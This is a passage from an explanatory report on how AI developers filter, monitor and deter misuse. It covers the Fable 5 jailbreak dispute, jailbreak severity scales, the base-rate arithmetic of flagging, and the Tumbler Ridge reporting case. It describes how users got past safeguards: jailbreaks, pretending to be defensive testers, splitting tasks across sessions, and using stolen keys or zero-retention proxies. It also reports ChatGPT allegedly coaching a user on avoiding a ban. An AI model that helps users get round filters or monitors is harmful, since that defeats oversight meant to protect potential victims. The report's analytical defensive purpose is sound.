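The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe and that the filter has no access to the model's internals. Its main limitation is that the proof uses a model specially constructed to find and solve the hidden puzzles. It shows that a model can exist for which no fast input filter works, but not that Claude or GPT is such a model. Ball and colleagues admit that their model is contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until somebody exploited them.

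They also prove a result about output filters that holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. It applies only where the harm in an answer is very hard to recognise, as in a long business plan that quietly shuts out certain customers. They note that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise.

A milder form of the same imbalance already exists. Zhu and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 could read several codes that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not, and Anthropic makes its filters from Haiku. The probe may be part of the answer. The theorem doesn't cover it, because it reads the internals of the stronger model. This exemption doesn't prove that the probe works, but once the model has deciphered a request, its internal activity may show what the request was.

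### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5 led Anthropic to tighten its filters. The company had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the public with the strictest filters it had ever used. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), government agencies, private testers and its own staff had attacked these safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. (FAR.AI's later search found none either.)

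Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to fix code that it had refused to review, then turned its output into tests of the repairs. Katie Moussouris writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that such demonstrations, known as proofs of concept, were Amazon's main worry, according to people familiar with its concerns. The test Moussouris describes may be the same code, because repeating an attack is one way to check that a repair works.

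Amazon took its findings to senior officials on Thursday, 11 June. Accounts of what happened next differ. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials spent nearly 24 hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. It also cites a person familiar with Anthropic's position, who told Fortune that the company suddenly got 90 minutes to withdraw it, with no earlier warning of a threat to national security.

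On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model within days, foreign adversaries could too. They also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the same method, according to a Semafor report cited by Financial Express. It is unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic said that nobody in the White House had raised this with the company. A senior official quoted by Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blamed the way Anthropic had responded to the concerns, so the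 government's complaint was partly about whether it could trust the company.

The officials were right that anyone could use such a simple technique, but the danger depended on what it made available. Anthropic tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the openly available Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Alex Stamos, a security expert who had talked to the technical staff involved, also told Axios that the findings didn't appear to be unique to Anthropic's models.

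Moussouris went further, objecting that these were ordinary defensive requests which Anthropic couldn't block without weakening the model for defenders, and that attackers would still have other models. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that she considered the technique easy but thought its risk was smaller than the model's value to defenders. She knows the field well and has helped negotiate export controls on hacking software. But she got the report from Anthropic and believed she was the only outside expert to have read it, so others couldn't check her account against the original.

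Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. When a request triggers the filter, the user gets a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. The filter also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's summary of their view includes no measurements.

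The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour. If Anthropic's 99 per cent figure is right, she was wrong about the technique in Amazon's report, which is the only one the figure covers, but the fix had the drawback she predicted. In a later post, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders while their adversaries carry on.

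### The safety margin

The extra false positives come from a deliberate choice by Anthropic. A filter scores each request and blocks it if the score reaches a threshold that the developer chooses. Anthropic sets the threshold low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that the filter also catches harmful ones that score slightly lower than they should. It calls this band of blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

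After the model's return, Anthropic published the four categories that its cyber filters try to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can check who is asking |
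| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large share as a margin |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, repairing known flaws | Allow, with some mistakes |

The man who wants ransomware falls into the prohibited category and the hired tester falls into the high-risk one, so the filter should block both.

Anthropic says Amazon's technique got through the edge of the margin and reached only routine defensive work. A wide margin makes this outcome more likely, since an attacker who gets slightly past the filter finds little of use there. It also lets Anthropic, which decides where the margin ends, call such a jailbreak minor. The tests on weaker models are better evidence than Anthropic's description, because others can repeat them. In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Techzine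 agreed that the jailbreak was minor but admitted to knowing few of the details.

The rarer misuse is, the more harmless requests a filter's safety margin blocks for each malicious one. If 100 of a million coding requests are malicious, a filter that catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest will stop 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about one in a hundred blocked requests is malicious. If the developer widens the margin to catch the last malicious request, and the share of harmless requests blocked rises to 2 per cent, the filter blocks about 10,000 more harmless requests. Sending blocked requests to a weaker model inconveniences users less, because they still get some help, though not from the model they chose.

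### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Much of the dispute in June came from the word "jailbreak", which covers both a trick that gets a model to repair code and one that removes all its safeguards. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began to draft a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. It has four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
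- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can learn of the technique.

Anthropic's draft adds up the four scores and converts the total to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but they may not lower it. A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets CJS-0 without further scoring, however broad or easy it is.

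Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it before then, when no other tool could, would have rated as serious. A jailbreak that gets a model to find it today rates zero, because every scanner detects it.

Under this rule, Amazon's technique would also rate zero if weaker models could really do everything it got Fable 5 to do. But Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, so the rating doesn't independently confirm the company's position.

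The current version comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Kumari, *Explained*). Version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework keeps the four criteria under slightly different names, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The framework scores each criterion from zero to three. Capability gain and breadth determine a jailbreak's severity, ease of use and ease of discovery determine its likelihood, and severity and likelihood together give a rating from low to critical. A jailbreak scores three for capability gain if it makes the model about as useful for attacks as it would be without safeguards, and three for breadth if it works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework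 before then.

The framework measures what a jailbreak adds to the tools already available, so its ratings will fall as those tools improve. That helps a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it is less useful to a government concerned with the total danger. If five companies' models can all be jailbroken to help with the same kind of attack, each company can rate its own jailbreak at zero because the other four models already offer that help.

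The scale also depends on people reporting the jailbreaks they find. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises Anthropic's reporting programme for Fable 5 because anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a secrecy agreement and can tell other affected developers about it. But Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the programme accepts only cyber jailbreaks, not ones for chemical or biological weapons. Most other developers exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes.

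## How do developers detect misuse, and what do they miss?

A criminal who finds a working jailbreak has no reason to report it, so developers also search their usage records for misuse. A filter has to classify a single exchange immediately, whereas investigators can take days to compare many conversations and check who pays for an account. But the user may already have what he wanted by the time they finish.

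### From a flag to the police

Suppose the man who wants ransomware has got past the refusals and the filter, and has spent an evening working on his program with Claude. Software will probably flag him before any person notices. Anthropic scores conversations with classifiers and with probes, which read a model's internal activity. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators together identified 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

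One suspicious conversation may mean little, so Anthropic also looks for patterns across many, using software that summarises conversations and analyses the summaries together. Its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a search through 30 days of activity associated with what the company calls adversarial state institutions. The search found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

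At OpenAI, a small team trained on the company's usage policies then reviews the chats of users who seem to be planning to harm others, and can ban their accounts. The company disclosed this in an August 2025 post, which Al-Sibai quoted in *OpenAI Says It's Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations*. She complained that it was still unclear which kinds of chat would reach the reviewers.

If the reviewers conclude that a user is a criminal, they look for the user's other accounts. These may share an internet address, a server or an unusual way of working. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to write fake news, using a script that always requested 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. Investigators also have to decide when to act. An immediate ban stops one account but alerts its owner. Waiting gives investigators time to find the other accounts,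 but the misuse continues in the meantime.

Developers usually ban users they catch misusing a model. When Anthropic sees signs that someone is reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country, it may first ask for proof of identity and ban only those who fail to provide it. Developers can also warn victims and other companies. For example, Anthropic discovered a Kenyan campaign of fake grassroots posts after OpenAI shared a tip about repeat offenders on its own platform. In serious cases, developers may go to the authorities.

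Developers disclose the outline of this process but few measurements. Anthropic's September report describes dozens of methods and lists technical traces that other companies can look for. It doesn't give the threshold for a flag, the share of flags that are false, the number of reviewers or the usual time from flag to ban. Developers have a good reason to keep the threshold secret, because an attacker who knew it could try to stay below it. The share of false flags would help an attacker much less, and outsiders need it to judge how many innocent people's conversations the reviewers read.

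### Why most flags are false

As with filters, most flags are likely to be false because malicious users are rare. A service might have 10 million accounts, 100 of them malicious. If its detector flags 95 per cent of the malicious accounts and 0.1 per cent of the others, it produces 95 true flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one flagged account in a hundred is malicious.

In general, if m is the share of accounts that are malicious, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of innocent accounts that it wrongly flags, then

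share of flags that are true = d × m ÷ (d × m + f × (1 − m))

Raising the detection rate, d, from 95 to 100 per cent would add just five true flags. Lowering the false-positive rate, f, helps far more, but even for half of the flags to be true, the detector must wrongly flag no more than about one in 105,000 innocent accounts.

If the developer banned everyone the detector flagged, it would ban about 10,000 innocent people. If staff instead spent 15 minutes reviewing each flagged account, they would need about 2,500 hours, or a month's work for 16 people. The developer could save most of that time by adding a second automatic check that keeps 90 per cent of the malicious accounts flagged and clears 99 per cent of the innocent ones.

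| Stage | Malicious accounts | Innocent accounts |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the detector | 95 | about 10,000 |
| Still flagged after the extra check | about 86 | about 100 |

Staff now have fewer than 200 accounts to read, and nearly half are malicious, but they miss another nine or ten malicious accounts. As with layers of filters, the gain also depends on the two checks making different mistakes. Both may wrongly flag a hired security tester's conversations, for example, because they resemble an attacker's.

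A developer can estimate its false flags by having people review a sample. It can't measure d in the same way, because nobody knows how many malicious accounts there are.

### What developers have caught

In the best-known case, Anthropic detected an espionage operation in mid-September 2025, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. Claude then did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

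Anthropic eventually detected the group through its sustained activity. At its peak, Claude was carrying out several operations per second, which no human team could do. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, and there was evidence that the group had already handed its access to other teams, which a ban could not undo. Anthropic did not say when the operation began, so the time to detection is unknown. An attacker working more slowly might have avoided detection for longer.

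OpenAI's count is broader but less detailed. Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) write in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that the company had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024, or roughly two a month. Their activities included scams, hacking, covert influence campaigns and attempts by authoritarian governments to control people. Nimmo and colleagues thought that attackers were using AI to speed up old methods, and that OpenAI's models gave them no new offensive capability.

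Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company agrees that the attacks themselves are familiar but thinks AI has changed how much one person can do. The table compares GTG-1002 with some of the newer cases.

| Operation | What alerted Anthropic | Known timing | What happened before the bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, espionage | Sustained activity | Bans over ten days, start unknown | A handful of intrusions among about 30 targets |
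| French-speaking political hacker | Not stated | Campaign lasted a month | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Investigations into influence campaigns in the region | Months | At least 8,913 articles, most with few readers |
| Russian-run radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | Tip from outside researchers | Not stated | Daily broadcasts on a local station |
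| Russian freelancers' attack drones | Investigation into suspected weapons work | Began in mid-May 2026, stopped by the end of August | Software tested in simulation and loaded onto real circuit boards |
| Guided weapons group in Yemen | Investigation into suspected weapons work | Not stated | One rocket test, apparently a failure |
| Commercial surveillance platform for the Gulf | Not stated | Banned in June 2026, during a pilot | Social media users sorted by location and politics, but no evidence of later steps such as phishing |

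On 11 September 2025, sites in the French agency's network published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other, a visible sign of coordination. The report covers only operations disrupted from December onwards, so the agency apparently kept its access for at least eleven more weeks.

How early a developer can intervene depends partly on the kind of misuse. Influence campaigns often need a model to plan and write their material, so Anthropic may see them before the public does. But a hacker can do damage within a single session. In one intrusion, suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Human review of flags the next morning would be too late to prevent that.

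Stolen access makes misuse even harder to detect. The political hacker used stolen keys belonging to Anthropic's legitimate customers, along with software that switched between the keys and mixed his traffic with the customers' own. Monitoring based on who owned each account would have attributed much of his activity to an established business.

These cases show what investigators can find, but not what share of misuse they miss. They include only misuse that was detected, and Anthropic chose them because they were notable or new and says they aren't typical. Anthropic also says it found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos. That could mean that better safeguards kept attackers away, or that nobody noticed the attackers.

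Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in the report from outside tips, so its own systems had apparently missed them until then. A developer could measure how much its monitoring misses by collecting cases that other companies or journalists found independently, or by asking a red team to imitate criminals, and then counting how many of those cases its monitoring had already flagged. Anthropic doesn't publish such a figure.

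Outsiders also cannot verify much of what the companies report. The National (2026) quoted an X user who accused the media of repeating Anthropic's unverifiable claims without asking questions. The criticism is fair for many details, but other investigators have documented parts of several cases. Microsoft published a report in July 2026 on how the Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report stole data and spread malware, and the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described the surveillance vendor's products in 2023.

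### Misuse split into harmless-looking parts

Most of the operations in the table didn't depend on any single forbidden answer. GTG-1002's software divided its attacks into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate alone. An Iranian group similarly divided its work into ordinary-looking web development requests. Claude refused nine out of ten of the group's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the group spread the work over smaller sessions.

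*LLM Censorship* predicted this weakness in filters, and *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) applies a similar argument to monitoring. Its attacker runs a weak model on his own computer that never refuses but can't do the hardest parts of the task, so he takes those parts to a stronger, guarded model as separate, innocent-looking questions. In one real-life example, a person who gets a remote job under a false identity may ask a chatbot for a cover letter and later for help with interview questions, as any honest applicant might. The paper concludes that a developer can't recognise this misuse from individual prompts and has to track evidence across separate conversations and users.

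Bayes' rule shows how much tracking can add. In the example with 10 million accounts, the odds that a given account is malicious start at about 1 to 100,000. Suppose each request on an account is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from an innocent user. After k such requests, the odds are

odds = 2^k ÷ 100,000

One request raises the odds that an account is malicious to 1 in 50,000, which is too low to justify suspicion. Seven requests raise the odds to about 1 in 780, and after 17 the account is more likely malicious than not. But if the attacker spreads the 17 requests over 17 accounts, the odds for each account stay at 1 in 50,000 unless investigators can link the accounts.

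The calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that every request adds independent evidence. A hired tester might send the same 17 requests for a good reason, and after the first few, the rest would do little to help a developer distinguish him from someone misusing the model. Tracking can establish what someone is building, but the developer may still need to know who he is and whether he has permission.

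In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested how well AI monitors recognise misuse split across requests in a conversation. They built about 6,200 simulated conversations in which an AI agent used tools such as email. One part of the test used 582 harmful tasks, each divided into three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless tasks for comparison. In another part, the harmful instruction came from a tool's output, such as an email the agent had read, rather than from the user.

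They tried 17 versions of the monitor. A score of 1 means that every harmful conversation looks more suspicious than every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on the divided tasks and 0.99 on the instructions hidden in tool outputs. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored only 0.52 on the hidden instructions.

Pramod and colleagues also measured whether the alarm came at a useful time. They gave a monitor credit only if its first alarm, at message t, satisfied

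E ≤ t ≤ O

Here E is the message in which the agent first commits to doing something harmful, and O is the action that completes the user's goal. In one example, the agent agrees at message 25 to send an email that tricks people into revealing their passwords. At message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker, so an alarm at message 71 would be too late.

All the monitors did poorly on this measure for the divided tasks, even though half of these tasks left a window of ten messages or more. The measure is strict because it also counts an alarm before E as a failure. A developer might welcome an early alarm about a malicious user, but the developer would have little evidence at that point, and a monitor that raises alarms so readily would also interrupt many innocent users.

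There are also reasons to be cautious about the 0.95. For the divided tasks, one AI model wrote the agent's side of every conversation and simulated the tools, so real attacks may look different. When Pramod and colleagues measured how many attacks a monitor caught, they allowed it to flag up to 10 per cent of harmless conversations. A service that flagged innocent accounts at that rate would wrongly flag about a million out of 10 million. The test also kept each attack in a single conversation, whereas real attackers can use several accounts.

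Giving a monitor more text may not solve the problem. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors that saw more of the history still missed the task, but one that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it. Such a record builds up evidence from one change to the next, much as the odds in the example above build up with each request.

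### When the developer keeps no records

A running record requires the developer to keep some information about past conversations. Some customers with confidential data, such as hospitals or law firms, don't want that. They may use the model under zero data retention, which means the developer doesn't keep their requests and answers.

The model can still refuse, and a filter can still block requests in real time, because both need the text only while the server is processing it. Once the text is gone, investigators can't compare today's conversation with last week's, check whether a flag was false or search old conversations for a newly discovered method. Depending on the contract, the developer may still know who paid and how much the customer used the model. But in the odds example, the odds would return to 1 to 100,000 with each new conversation unless the developer could at least keep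 a score from earlier ones.

One of the biological cases in Anthropic's September report shows how people can exploit this. In May 2026 a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such research can help with vaccines or make the virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work would take place at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further.

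Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform disguised their locations and used a zero-retention service to hide what they wrote. Anthropic seems to have discovered the operation only because a blocked request that would normally have gone through the platform arrived by another route.

Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform. The operator was back within days, and the scientists continued to reach Claude through companies with zero-retention arrangements. Anthropic concluded that it can offer its most advanced biological capabilities safely only if it can verify users' identities and retain some data. That conclusion also suits a company that wants more control over its customers, but it is hard to see how investigators could have followed the platform's users without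 any records. Similarly, a developer may not see any of the conversations that customers have on classified government networks.

### Privacy and wrongful bans

Records that help investigators can also compromise the privacy of innocent users. In the earlier example, a developer has to scan 10 million accounts to find 95 malicious ones, and its staff may read the conversations of thousands of innocent people. Outsiders may also seek access to stored conversations. Al-Sibai notes that the New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI over training data sought large numbers of ChatGPT logs. OpenAI resisted on privacy grounds, which she found hard to reconcile with its scanning of the same conversations.

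Anthropic's investigators saw messages from people who had never chosen to use Claude. The company alleges that the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and collected the answers to train their models. The messages contained internal company documents, surveillance data and working passwords, including some for a Russian government database. The customers probably didn't know that Anthropic could read their messages.

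Wrongful bans are another drawback, and nobody outside the companies can say how common they are. About 4 per cent of appeals to Anthropic in the second half of 2024 succeeded, but this doesn't measure the share of bans that were wrong, because some innocent users don't appeal and reviewers can reject justified appeals. The figures also don't show how many of the users were researchers.

Security researchers and biologists are more likely than most users to be wrongly flagged, because their legitimate work resembles what the detectors look for. In one of Anthropic's cases, a scientist used Claude to build a collection of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones. The stated aim was to develop painkillers and antidepressants, but some of the molecules could cause paralysis. In another case, a scientist redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the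 toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

Anthropic banned both in May 2026 for evading its regional restrictions. It doesn't claim that the scientists in its biological cases intended harm, and it withheld their names to protect them. The bans weren't mistakes under that rule, but they may have stopped useful medical research. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably detect a user's intent in such technical fields. The vetted access it recommends would spare researchers some mistaken blocks and bans, but they would have to tell the company more about themselves.

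### When should a developer call the police?

Banning a user from one service doesn't protect anyone he plans to attack. In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring identified the ChatGPT account of a teenager in British Columbia for "furtherance of violent activities". The company banned the account and considered telling the Canadian police, but decided the case didn't meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others (The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* gives the company's account).

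On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, then five pupils and a teaching assistant at a nearby school, before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the police after learning of the shooting.

About a dozen employees had debated what to do about the account, and some had urged the company's leaders to warn the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*. OpenAI defended its high threshold for contacting the police by saying that an unannounced visit from officers can be distressing and that reports raise privacy concerns (CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026)). In 2025, it had said that, to respect users' privacy, it didn't refer self-harm cases to the police. Al-Sibai welcomed that policy because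 police often lack the training to handle a mental health crisis and can make it worse.

Any threshold for reporting users to the police is hard to set because attacks are rare. Suppose reviewers ban 1,000 people a year for violent messages and one of those people later attacks someone. If the developer reported all 1,000, the police would have to look into 999 people who weren't going to attack anyone. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on what the police do, since checking their own files is much less intrusive than turning up at someone's door.

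Such a check might have found something in this case. The police already knew the teenager from earlier contacts over her mental health. CityNews reports that the gaming platform Roblox had also banned her, after finding that her account was involved in a game about a virtual shooting spree. OpenAI, Roblox and the police each had part of the evidence, as happens when an attacker divides a task between several accounts. No one has proven that a report from OpenAI would have prevented the attack.

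Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April for not telling the police. Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits that month, and 30 more followed in September. On 21 September, the government of British Columbia also sued the company and Altman. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the province sued in California and alleges that OpenAI failed to warn the police after flagging the conversations. The province wants compensation for its costs and a court order that would change how OpenAI handles conversations about violence.

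A few days later, Mother Jones reported in an investigation that ChatGPT had given the shooter tips on how to avoid another ban (MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026)). The Canadian government said the report raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026)). If the account is accurate, OpenAI's decision to rely on a ban looks weaker, because its own model was helping her get round it.

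Anthropic did go to the police in the Florida case, and the woman whose messages it passed on could go to prison. Tumbler Ridge shows what may happen when a company doesn't report a user. Neither outcome proves that the company involved made the wrong decision given what it knew at the time.

The South Korean lawyer Jeong Ho-seon (2026) writes in a column for the news site iNews24 that the courts in the Tumbler Ridge cases have to decide whether OpenAI had a legal duty to act. OpenAI's threshold is an internal rule, so not meeting it doesn't settle that question. The plaintiffs say that the safety team recommended telling the police and that executives chose only to suspend the account. OpenAI denies that the named executives were involved. The plaintiffs also claim that ChatGPT was a defective product because it accepted and reinforced violent thoughts instead of discouraging them.

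Jeong points out that a company can face legal trouble whether or not it reports a user. In South Korea, no statute requires private platforms to report plans for ordinary violent crimes, but a company that volunteers a user's conversations to investigators may have to prove that someone's life or safety was in urgent danger. A company that looks for dangerous conversations may also take on more responsibility than one that never looks, which could give developers a reason to monitor less. He recommends that companies settle beforehand who makes the decision and how to weigh the threat's specificity, whether it has an identifiable target and how soon it might happen. He also recommends keeping a tamper-proof record of each decision.

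## Does the risk of being caught deter misuse, or move it to other models?

Bans and police reports come after someone has broken the rules, but the prospect of them may deter other people. Refusals and filters can also deter people, since someone who expects to fail may not try. A developer's records don't show the misuse prevented in this way. If the people who are deterred use another company's model instead, the developer sees less misuse, but the total may hardly change.

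The usual terms for these effects come from military strategy. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) traces the distinction between deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial to Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Deterrence by punishment threatens an attacker with losses far greater than anything he could gain. Deterrence by denial convinces him that the attack would fail. Refusals and filters deter by denial, while bans, lawsuits and prosecutions deter by punishment. Monitoring can do either, depending on whether it finds the misuse before the user gets what he wants.

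### When misuse pays

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, applied the economist's usual account of choice to crime. A person commits an offence if he expects more from it than from spending his time and money on something else. On this view, criminals have much the same motives as other people but face different costs and benefits. Applied to AI, misuse pays if

s·B > C + d·L

Here s is the chance that the misuse succeeds, B is what the user gains if it does, and C is the effort required, including the jailbreak. The user is caught and sanctioned with probability d, and then loses L.

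Suppose the man who wants ransomware would make $20,000 if he succeeded and has a 20 per cent chance of success, so the attempt is worth $4,000 to him on average. The jailbreak costs him $1,400 of work, and he has a 5 per cent chance of being caught. If the only sanction is a ban, and a new account costs $20, his expected loss from being caught is $1, and he gains about $2,600 on average by trying. If he would instead face prosecution, which he would pay $100,000 to avoid, his expected loss from being caught is $5,000, and he loses $2,400 on average by trying.

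Better detection changes little in this example when the sanction is a ban. Even if the developer caught him every time, his expected loss would rise only from $1 to $20. A ban can still matter if it comes before he has finished, because it lowers s, his chance of success.

Casual users gain so little from most forbidden answers that a small effort deters them. An organised group may have a much larger B, and a state-sponsored group has little to fear from a foreign court. The condition is less accurate for people acting in anger or despair, who may not weigh the consequences at all.

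Becker also asked how many offences a society should leave unpunished, given that police and courts cost money. Developers have a similar choice. They could catch more misuse by flagging more accounts, but they would have to pay more reviewers and would suspect more innocent users.

### Certainty and severity

In the condition above, doubling the chance of being caught has the same effect as doubling the loss. But research on ordinary crime suggests that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reached that conclusion in a review of the research (Nagin, in *Deterrence*). The US Department of Justice's research agency calls certainty "vastly more powerful" in *Five Things About Deterrence* (NIJ, 2016), but that publication relies on an earlier review by Nagin, so it isn't independent support.

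Several of the studies he considers most convincing found that longer or harsher sentences deterred little. When Richmond, Virginia, began sending people with criminal records to federal court for gun crimes, where they faced much longer sentences, the threat had no apparent effect on gun homicides. In Florida, young people's offending did not fall noticeably when they turned 18 and faced adult courts. California's "three strikes" law, which threatened a very long sentence for a third serious offence, reduced arrests among people with two strikes by about 20 per cent, but the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

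Short jail sentences can deter people if they are nearly certain. In a randomised trial, people with unpaid court fines were much more likely to pay when they faced an imminent threat of jail, even for a short time. Nagin concludes from this that a consequence has to be unpleasant but not harsh. A ban that costs the user $20 may not be unpleasant enough, however reliably a developer imposes it.

The evidence also suggests that police deter more crime by being visible beforehand than by investigating afterwards. In one randomised experiment, doubling patrols in high-crime areas reduced calls about crime by 6 to 13 per cent. Faster responses to emergency calls didn't help the police catch more offenders, perhaps because most people call well after the crime. Nagin concludes that police deter crime mainly as sentinels, whose presence makes an opportunity look too risky.

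By analogy, telling users that a filter has blocked their request might deter misuse more than an investigation they never hear about. Developers can publicise that they catch people while keeping their thresholds and methods secret.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI users. Part of the deterrent effect of an arrest comes from family, friends and employers finding out, but nobody finds out when a developer bans an anonymous account. Policing also deters some crimes more than others. After the German occupiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in September 1944, street robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected. Much AI misuse resembles fraud more than robbery, because it takes place in private, where no patrol could see it.

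Raising the perceived risk doesn't always change behaviour either. In another study in Nagin's review, young American men estimated their chance of going to jail if they stole a car. Their estimates rose by an average of 5.2 percentage points when they became old enough to be tried as adults, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

### How effort and detection reinforce each other

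Someone who searches for a jailbreak may risk detection with every attempt. If q is the risk per attempt and he needs n attempts, his chance of finishing unnoticed is

(1 − q)^n

If each attempt carries a 1 per cent risk of being caught and a jailbreak takes 300 attempts, about one attacker in twenty (4.9 per cent) will finish it without being caught. That share rises to about 74 per cent if the jailbreak takes only 30 attempts, or if it takes 300 but the risk per attempt is only 0.1 per cent.

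When the risk of detection per attempt (q) is small, the chance of finishing unnoticed depends almost entirely on q multiplied by the number of attempts (n). Doubling either q or n cuts the share of attackers who finish unnoticed from one in twenty to about one in 400. Doubling both cuts it to about one in 180,000. A safeguard that forces an attacker to make more attempts therefore makes monitoring more effective, even if it never stops him by itself.

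This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which is often wrong because a monitor can miss the same people every time. Suppose half of all attackers use a style that the monitor detects in 2 per cent of attempts, and the other half use a disguise that it never detects. The average risk is still 1 per cent per attempt, but just over half of the attackers finish 300 attempts undetected, instead of 5 per cent.

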